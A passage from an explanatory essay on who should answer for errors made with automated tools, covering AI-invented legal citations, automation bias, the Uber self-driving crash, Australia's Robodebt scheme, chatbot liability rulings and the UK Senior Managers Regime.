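Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings. His database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and late November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 new rulings in that time. The rest were probably older rulings that he found late, and he will presumably find more rulings from recent months too. Rulings also lag behind filings. The Ohio lawyer filed her brief in spring 2025, and the federal court fined her that October.

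Errors may also be shifting to kinds that courts are less likely to notice. A brief can cite a real case for a point the case never decided, and checking that the case exists won't reveal the error.

### Data that would settle it

Researchers could take a random sample of filings from each month since 2022 and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references from 2025. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors.

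An audit of court filings would show how common invented cases are, including those nobody has caught. To learn whether lawyers had become more careful, researchers would also need to know how many of the filings used AI, which confidential surveys of lawyers might show, and how often the tools of the time invented cases, which experiments like Liu and colleagues' can measure.

Researchers would still need to separate the effect of penalties from that of training and publicity. Changes in court rules could help, because they happen at different times in different places. Florida now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). California's bar has proposed a similar duty, and Texas has proposed treating a signature on a filing as a statement that its citations are genuine. If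 invented cases became rarer in Florida than in states that had not changed their rules, the rule would probably be part of the reason. The same comparison would work for courts that start imposing heavier fines.

### Whether lawyers expect to be caught

A penalty deters a careless lawyer only if she thinks that her filing might contain an invented case and that someone might trace it to her. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. No penalty would be large enough to make a lawyer check if she assumes the tool is never wrong. She might learn that chatbots invent cases from news of other people's penalties, but a warning could tell her that without punishing anyone.

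Lawyers who know the risk may think it small. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so 361 rulings in nine months amount to roughly one for every 3,600 lawyers. The risk must be higher for those who file AI drafts unchecked, but nobody can say how much higher. The fines are often small as well. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts total penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000, or around $300 for each of Charlotin's 462 cases, though the two figures may not cover the same courts. Some lawyers don't pay. By March 2026 the Ohio lawyer had paid nothing towards her $7,500 penalty, despite agreeing to instalments of $250 a month.

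Even an obvious risk of detection doesn't stop everyone. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the invented citations came after the filer was already on notice of the problem. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. These repeat cases are weaker evidence, because some of the later filings may have preceded the first ruling. About 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, though she doesn't compare this with the share of all litigation that such firms handle. Lawyers in small firms often have nobody else to check their work, and several lawyers have told courts that they ran out of time, a problem that a larger fine would not solve.

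Making detection more likely looks more promising than increasing penalties. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Awards like this give opposing lawyers a reason to check citations. Courts could also run every filing through an automatic checker on arrival and send back any that cite a case the checker can't find. Almost every lawyer would then expect false citations to be caught, and courts would rarely need to fine anyone.

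Such a checker would have limits. The best system Liu and colleagues tested reliably detected non-existent cases but caught only 52.8% of wrong page references. It also raised many false alarms, so a person would have to review what it flagged. And if lawyers focus on what they expect to be questioned about, as the students in Skitka's simulator did, they might check that every case exists without reading any of them.

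Medical regulators take a similar position to the courts on personal responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI, and Australia's regulator of health practitioners says the same. The Australian government's policy on its own use of AI places a duty higher up, requiring each agency to name an accountable official. Penalties are likely to deter less in medicine than in law, because a doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear may never learn of the error. The patient may go elsewhere or get worse for some other reason, and unlike a lawyer, the doctor has no opponent looking for her mistakes.

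## Is it fair to blame a user who could hardly have caught the error?

Lawyers can usually check a citation themselves, but many people who work with automated advice are in a worse position. A benefits caseworker may have two minutes for each file, see a risk score without any reasons, and need a manager's permission to depart from it. The argument against blaming her goes roughly like this:

1. People deserve blame for an error only if they knew or should have known that something was wrong, and could have done something about it.
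2. Many users of automated advice lack the time, information or authority to notice its errors and correct them.
3. Blaming those users for the errors is therefore often unjust.

### Knowledge and control

The idea that blame requires knowledge and control goes back at least to Aristotle, and few people reject it outright. But people can be at fault for their own ignorance, as were the lawyers who never asked whether a chatbot could be wrong. They can also be at fault for losing control. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but we still blame him if he set out exhausted. Whether a user is to blame therefore depends on their earlier choices as well as on what they could have done in the final moment.

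Nobody has counted how many users lack the time, information or authority to correct a tool, but each of these problems is real. Investigators can easily underestimate a shortage of time because they usually look at one case. Suppose a caseworker receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, 5% of them are wrong, and a ten-minute check always reveals the error. If she does nothing else, she can check 48 of them. Choosing at random, she will catch two or three of the day's ten errors. If one she misses ruins somebody, an investigator can truthfully report that a ten-minute check would have caught it. But she could not have checked every file, so it would be unfair to blame her just for missing that error. It would be fair to ask how she chose which files to check, and to blame her if she checked none.

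Sometimes a user has nothing to check the system's advice against. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask whether people should answer for harm if everything they knew about an event came through the system. They also describe "responsibility-authority double binds", in which someone is responsible for a result but has no power to change it.

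Users may also have the authority to override a system but put themselves at risk by using it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, mention doctors who want to prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk from opioids. These doctors may become known as "overprescribers" and could even lose their licences. That pressure reduces their blame for following bad advice but doesn't remove it, because they could still have accepted the risk and refused.

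One reply is that professionals who accept a role also accept its duties, so a radiologist who can't check a scan properly should refuse to sign the report. This is partly right, because a lack of time on the day doesn't excuse a radiologist who had months to tell her managers the job was impossible. If she signs for a scan she hasn't looked at, she also misleads the patient, however busy she is.

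However, accepting a duty doesn't give anyone the ability to perform it. A lifeguard who agrees to watch five beaches at once will miss swimmers in trouble. He is at fault for agreeing and for keeping quiet about the problem, but that is a different fault from ignoring a swimmer he could have saved. The reply is also weaker the more a person stands to lose by refusing. A senior consultant can probably turn down an unsafe workload and keep her job, while an agency worker who does the same may not be able to pay the rent.

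### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Douer and Meyer write that designers often keep a human in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to do so.

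The public seems willing to blame a user who could hardly have caught the error. In an experiment in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people rated how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were for a crash. They mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid it.

Rafaela Vasquez is the best-known candidate for a moral crumple zone. On the evening of 18 March 2018, she was behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

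The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg, but classified her as a vehicle |
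| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software kept changing its classification, and ignored her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a collision was imminent, but held off braking for a second |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer left |

Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms and to give the driver a chance to take over. If braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the software did not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

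According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she hadn't. Her lawyers later argued that she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

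Uber's decisions had made Vasquez's job harder and any lapse more dangerous. When she began training, Uber put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It also set Volvo's automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on and its sensors working perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, and in the other three it slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her. Uber's software also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect this.

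Uber had reason to know that its drivers might not be watching the road. Cameras filmed them, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and tend to get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

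Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The local county attorney had a conflict of interest because his office had worked with Uber, so he passed the case to Sheila Polk, another county's attorney. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but she didn't explain why in her letter. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez could have seen.

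Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

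I think Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone.

Vasquez had chosen to stream a television show, and she could probably have prevented the death by keeping her eyes on the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect a driver to respond instantly, but Vasquez had little time left only because she had been looking down. Some blame is therefore fair. A driver whose mind had wandered after forty uneventful minutes would be a clearer example of a crumple zone. Vasquez's case fits the term in that Uber removed other safeguards, relied on one person to do something people do badly, and faced no criminal charge when she failed.

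Blaming Uber more wouldn't require blaming Vasquez less. Douer and Meyer describe an existing model that scores a person's causal responsibility for a past outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. If Vasquez had watched the road, Herzberg would probably have lived with nothing else changed, so *N* is 0 and Vasquez scores 1. Uber also scores 1, because leaving Volvo's braking on would probably have been enough. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, and they don't measure blame, since Herzberg would also score 1 for not using a crosswalk.

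### How much difference does the user make?

Douer and Meyer wanted a measure that would help people design systems, so theirs averages over many cases instead of examining one accident. For a tool that gives a user one of two answers, the formula is

responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X),

where X is the user's action and Y is the tool's answer. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

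The user's action has an entropy of 1 if she is equally likely to choose either option, and 0 if she always chooses the same one. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about her action once the tool's answer is known. Her responsibility is 0 if she always follows the tool, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her actions are unrelated to its answers.

For example, suppose a tool recommends approving half of all loan applications, and a loan officer overrules 10% of its approvals and 10% of its rejections. She also approves half of the applications overall, so H(X) = 1. For any given answer from the tool, there is a 90% chance that she agrees, so

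H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

and her responsibility is 0.47. If she overruled only 1% of the answers, it would be 0.08.

This measures the officer's influence, not how well she uses it. She would score 1 if she ignored the tool and flipped a coin, and 0 if she approved everything it recommended without reading it, even with contrary evidence on her desk. In the second case, it would be perverse to excuse her because she contributed nothing, since that is what she did wrong.

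Theoretical responsibility, as Douer and Meyer call it, is a better guide to fairness. It is the score of a user who makes the best possible use of the tool and of her own information. If even this user would nearly always follow the tool, most people in the job could make little difference. Douer and Meyer find that this is often true even when humans perform major functions, and conclude that policies that keep a human in the loop can be misleading. But they assume in their model that users know how good the tool is, and they leave out time pressure. An average can also hide the rare case in which the user has decisive evidence, as Jager did when he held Killinger's driving licence.

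*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a later experiment on how people judge responsibility, in which 60 engineering students worked in pairs. The actor in each pair sorted imaginary factory items into intact and defective ones by the height of a rectangle on a screen, with help from an alert system. The observer sat behind and watched. Each pair used two systems, for 100 items each. The accurate system detected 87% of defects and gave false alarms for 13% of intact items. The less accurate one detected 69% and gave false alarms for 31%, which was about as well as the actors could do alone.

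| | Less accurate system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of an ideal user | 69% | 12% |
| Actors' measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their own responsibility (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actors' responsibility (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The actors relied on the accurate system too little. Judging from their average responses, they caught about 78% of the defects and rejected about 17% of the intact items, so they would have done better by always following its advice. A user who feels obliged to contribute can therefore make the results worse.

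Both actors and observers recognised that the actors contributed less with the accurate system, but the observers saw a smaller difference. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold users responsible for bad outcomes when the users were right to trust the system. The difference in this experiment was modest, and participants rated the actors' contribution, not their blame. But a manager who reads one file after an accident may well misjudge more than the observers, who had watched every decision. Users' own accounts can be biased too. The actors rated the less accurate system as worse than themselves at detecting defects, although it was equally good.

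### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

A user who never checked and a user who found contrary evidence but followed the tool anyway can get the same responsibility score. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that their faults are different. They define weak automation bias as following a tool without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following it despite attending to such evidence. Vasquez's failure resembles the weak form, because she wasn't looking at the road, while Jager's resembles the strong form.

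Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, because the user should have taken more care. With strong automation bias, the user did look, but treated the tool as a higher authority than her own judgement. They argue that this violates a duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. An officer who says that the evidence pointed the other way but the system is usually right has given a reason to trust the system in general, but hasn't justified arresting this particular man.

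There is some evidence that people defer in this way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

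One objection is that deferring may be rational for an expert who is unsure of herself and has good reason to think the AI is more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contain too few gig workers, but accepts the label because the AI has usually been right.

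He is at fault, because he had a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case. But the pathologists may have had no such reason. When they deferred, they couldn't know whether doing so would improve an estimate or spoil it. Counting all 38 spoiled estimates as bias makes fault depend on how the decision turned out, which is the problem with outcome accountability.

Neither fault applies if the evidence was inaccessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise, without unreasonable burden, that it contradicts the tool. They also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. They apply this to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. Evidence suggests that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target. If the analysts had no time to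 verify targets, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias.

This correctly draws attention to whoever set the pace, but it doesn't clear the analysts. People who approve lethal strikes know whether they have checked them, and the duty to refuse is strongest when a mistake would kill someone.

### Does human oversight protect the public or the tool?

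Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty tools and shift blame to front-line staff. If a public body may use a risky tool as long as an official reviews the output, the review can make the tool seem safe even if she misses its errors. When the tool fails, she is the obvious person to blame. Spatola similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater" if reviewers lack the practical conditions for real scrutiny.

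The best reply is that this is an argument against oversight that exists in name only, and oversight can be improved. After Herzberg's death, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and installed a system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's automatic braking on too, so that a driver's lapse was less likely to kill someone. Removing the human might also leave nobody who could explain the decision to the people affected.

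That reply works only if the reviewers catch errors. A public body could test this by planting known errors in the normal caseload. If reviewers catch only 5% of them, the body shouldn't present the review as a safeguard, and it would usually be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing one of the other 95%. Green's criticism is therefore strongest where nobody has tested the reviewers.

### When is it fair to hold a user answerable?

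It takes much less to justify asking a user for an explanation than to justify blaming her. A caseworker who had two minutes and no access to the file can say so, and this may be how her managers learn that the job is impossible. It is reasonable to ask any user to explain a decision, provided that the people asking would accept "I couldn't have known" as an answer. Blaming or punishing her is justified only if she also met these conditions:

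- She knew or should have known that the tool could make this kind of error, and that catching it was part of her job.
- She could get evidence against the tool's advice, and someone with her training would have recognised what it meant.
- She had time to look, given everything else she had to do.
- She could have corrected the error or refused to sign without an unreasonable cost to herself.

If a user's own conduct left her unable to catch an error, she can't use that inability as an excuse. Vasquez couldn't have avoided Herzberg in the last second, but she could have been watching during the five seconds before it.

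To apply these conditions, an investigator could give the same case to several careful colleagues, mixed in with their ordinary work and under the same time limits. If most of them catch the error, the user probably should have caught it too. If hardly any do, punishing her would be unfair, and her replacement would probably miss a similar error.

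## Should the organisation and its executives answer for how a tool is used?

The main argument for holding the deploying organisation responsible is that it controls the user's working conditions, including her caseload, targets, training and what happens if she disagrees with the tool. If she misses an error that most careful colleagues would also have missed, her employer may be better placed than she is to prevent the next one.

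Only the employer can hire help for the caseworker who had time to check just 48 of her 200 daily recommendations. With 5% of the recommendations wrong, a second caseworker who only checked recommendations would catch another 2.4 errors a day on average. At $300 a day, she would cost $125 per error caught, which is worth paying if a wrong decision does more than $125 of harm. But that harm falls on the claimants, so an employer that looks only at its own budget saves money by not hiring her. If it had to compensate claimants for wrong decisions, it would have a reason to hire her.

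The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. With automated advice this is often the organisation, although in Reno, Jager could have checked Killinger's wallet at no expense. The organisation also has information that no single user has. A caseworker sees only her own files, while her managers can compare everyone's and might notice that a whole team has not overruled the tool in six months.

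### Patriot and AEGIS

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels. The user level covers a user's experience and her confidence in herself and the system. The technical level covers the system's design, including its interface and the feedback it gives. The organisational level covers training, procedures and policies. The report illustrates the organisational level by comparing two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without human input or leave the decision to a person.

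The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said operators trained through rote drills and got little practice in judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the mistaken target. The operators had the authority to refuse, but the Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

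The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar contact on an AEGIS ship, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. In 1988, the crew of one AEGIS ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending. Their failure to use correct information contributed to far more deaths than over-reliance on Patriot did.

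The comparison makes it plausible that an organisation's habits affect how much its staff rely on a tool, but it can't show how large the effect is, because it covers only a few accidents, 15 years apart, in two services with different missions. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it may not describe what that crew had learned.

Sometimes the organisation trusts the system more than its users do. Kahn and colleagues also discuss the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. The system reported shortfalls that did not exist. Many sub-postmasters disputed the figures, but the Post Office trusted the system and held them accountable for errors they had no means of correcting.

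### How Robodebt raised its debts

Australia's welfare agency, the Department of Human Services, had long compared the incomes that benefit recipients reported with tax office records to find mismatches for staff to investigate. In 2015, the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that largely removed this human check, so a mismatch could become a debt without anyone investigating it.

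Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually showed only a total for a longer period, often a year. The department divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. It sent recipients a notice asking them to confirm or correct the figures. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from up to five years earlier, the department could use the average to calculate a debt.

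Averaging income gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the social security expert Peter Whiteford said it had been known "for a long time" that many recipients' earnings were not steady. As an invented example, suppose somebody earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then is unemployed for the other half and correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

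| | True figures | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while working | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight while unemployed | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight while unemployed | $500 | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The software did this arithmetic as intended. The error was in the method the department had chosen, so a more attentive caseworker could not have fixed it. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. InQld's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people.

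### What officials and ministers knew

A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis.

Officials doubted its legality before it began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law did not allow debts to be calculated in this way. Early in 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the proposal would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet mentioned neither income averaging nor the need for legislation. Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, called the omission an oversight. According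 to The Canberra Times, Holmes instead concluded that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and had stayed silent because Morrison wanted to pursue it. Holmes also found that Morrison had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed (quoted by Shorten in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

The government had several later chances to stop the scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that succeeded Morrison's, says that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts repeatedly raised concerns. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but a senior official misled him, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Stuart Robert, a minister who defended it in 2019,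 cited statistics about the debts' accuracy "which he knew could not be right", according to a passage of the commission's report quoted in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The government gave up averaging only after a Federal Court challenge that year.

The Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt for A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but according to InQld it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

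Individuals faced much lighter consequences. Campbell resigned from the public service in July 2023. The following year, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct, but it could not discipline those who had already left. The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, its inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

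The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, names two people who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither for prosecution, because some of their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

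### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. In Robodebt, one department designed the scheme and another was responsible for the policy. Lawyers gave advice, officials left it out of a submission, a minister presented the submission and the Cabinet approved it. Several of these people could say that somebody else should have spoken up. The two inquiries differed in emphasis about Morrison. Holmes criticised him for not informing Cabinet properly, while the Anti-Corruption Commission, which was considering only corruption, pointed to the officials who had advised him.

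Dividing responsibility among many people can also make wrongdoing more likely. Suppose that an official can stop an unlawful scheme by objecting, but that this would harm her career as much as a penalty of 50. Stopping the scheme would spare those responsible an expected penalty of 200. An official who faced the whole penalty would object. If ten officials expect to share it equally, each avoids a penalty of only 20 by objecting, so none of them does.

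Adding watchdogs doesn't necessarily solve this. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write of "many hands and eyes" because public bodies also have many audiences. Robodebt's officials answered to ministers, Parliament and the Ombudsman, but each depended largely on what the officials chose to disclose.

One common response is to make the organisation liable as a whole, so that a victim doesn't have to work out which official was at fault. Another is to name one senior person in advance who will have to account for the tool. Organisational liability compensates victims, but the money comes from shareholders or, in Robodebt's case, from taxpayers, including some of the victims. Personal accountability affects the people who make the decisions, but few of them could pay for the damage.

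### Making the organisation liable

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and argues that it should be equally liable if it uses AI. Otherwise the company would have a perverse incentive to replace its staff with AI, which would be cheaper and would also absolve it of blame.

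This argument is strongest where the organisation has removed the human from the decision. If a caseworker carelessly approves a bad recommendation, her employer is often already liable for her negligence. It would be odd if the employer could escape that liability by dismissing her and letting the software decide.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. In May 2026 a German appeal court in Hamm rejected a similar argument from a cosmetic medicine company, whose website chatbot had falsely described its two doctors as specialists. The court held the doctors, who were also the company's managing directors, responsible for the false claims (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). It gave permission to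 appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

A case against Google tested whether an organisation can instead pass responsibility to the user. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Google's AI had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

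On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. German courts normally treat a search engine as an intermediary that must act only when someone reports an obvious violation. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement, because it contained conclusions found in none of the linked pages and only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it.

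Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is not usually excused just because further research could have disproved the statement. They compared the summary to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, for which the publisher is liable even if the full story is accurate. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

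This reasoning fits the evidence on automation bias, which gives little reason to expect that most users will check. A simpler reason to reject the defence here is that the publisher was not the user. Even if every reader ought to have checked, the publisher should not have to bear the damage because readers were careless. The defence is stronger when the person who relied on the tool is also the one harmed, as with Air Canada's customer, but the tribunal rejected it there too.

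The Munich decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is a preliminary injunction, not an award of damages, and Google said in June that it was not yet final. The publisher had complained to Google in February, and the judges left open whether Google would have had to check the summary without a complaint. Google both built and deployed the system, so the case doesn't help divide responsibility between a developer and its customer. The Hamm case is a better guide to the duties of an organisation that deploys a tool.

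Four days later a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over Google's AI summaries, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent law firm Grünecker, finds this closer to how AI search works and warns that broad liability could encourage providers to restrict too much. The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings could survive on appeal, but they clearly disagree about whose statement a summary is.

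### Whom citizens hold responsible

Public bodies may also face political consequences when a tool fails, whatever the courts decide. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands to judge a public body that had discriminated against citizens. Participants held it no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, but they held it more responsible for an algorithm developed in-house than for one developed externally.

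Buying a tool could therefore protect a public body from some of the blame, even though it chose the tool and decided how to use it. The researchers warn that this could weaken accountability for outsourced technology. A body that mainly wanted to avoid criticism might buy a worse tool rather than build a better one.

Wang and colleagues studied who should explain a public body's use of AI, and to whom. Their participants considered humans more legitimate in this role than an AI system, and the officials who operated the system more legitimate than its developers. They preferred the explanation to be given to citizens rather than to political leaders or experts. These findings give some support for keeping accountability close to where the tool is used. However, people may want to hear from the official who handled their case without thinking that she deserves the blame. Both studies used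 invented scenarios, and neither can show whether public anger changes what organisations do.

### Naming a senior manager

British banking has the best-known system for making executives personally accountable. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, another example of the problem of many hands. In response, the UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime in 2016 and later extended it to most other financial firms.

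Regulators must approve each senior manager before she starts work. The firm gives the regulators a statement of what she is responsible for, and it must assign certain duties that they prescribe to somebody. Larger firms also keep a map of who is responsible for what, which makes gaps easier to see. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban her if she did not take the steps to prevent it that could reasonably have been expected of a person in her position.

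This "reasonable steps" test is a form of process accountability. A manager isn't liable just because something went wrong, and regulators have to prove that she didn't take reasonable steps. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had, but dropped the idea before applying it to anyone. Delegating a task can be reasonable, provided the manager picks someone competent and keeps asking about progress.

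The case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, shows how the test applies to technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by another company in the same banking group. The platform failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts a vendor's claims about an AI tool without testing them could face similar criticism.

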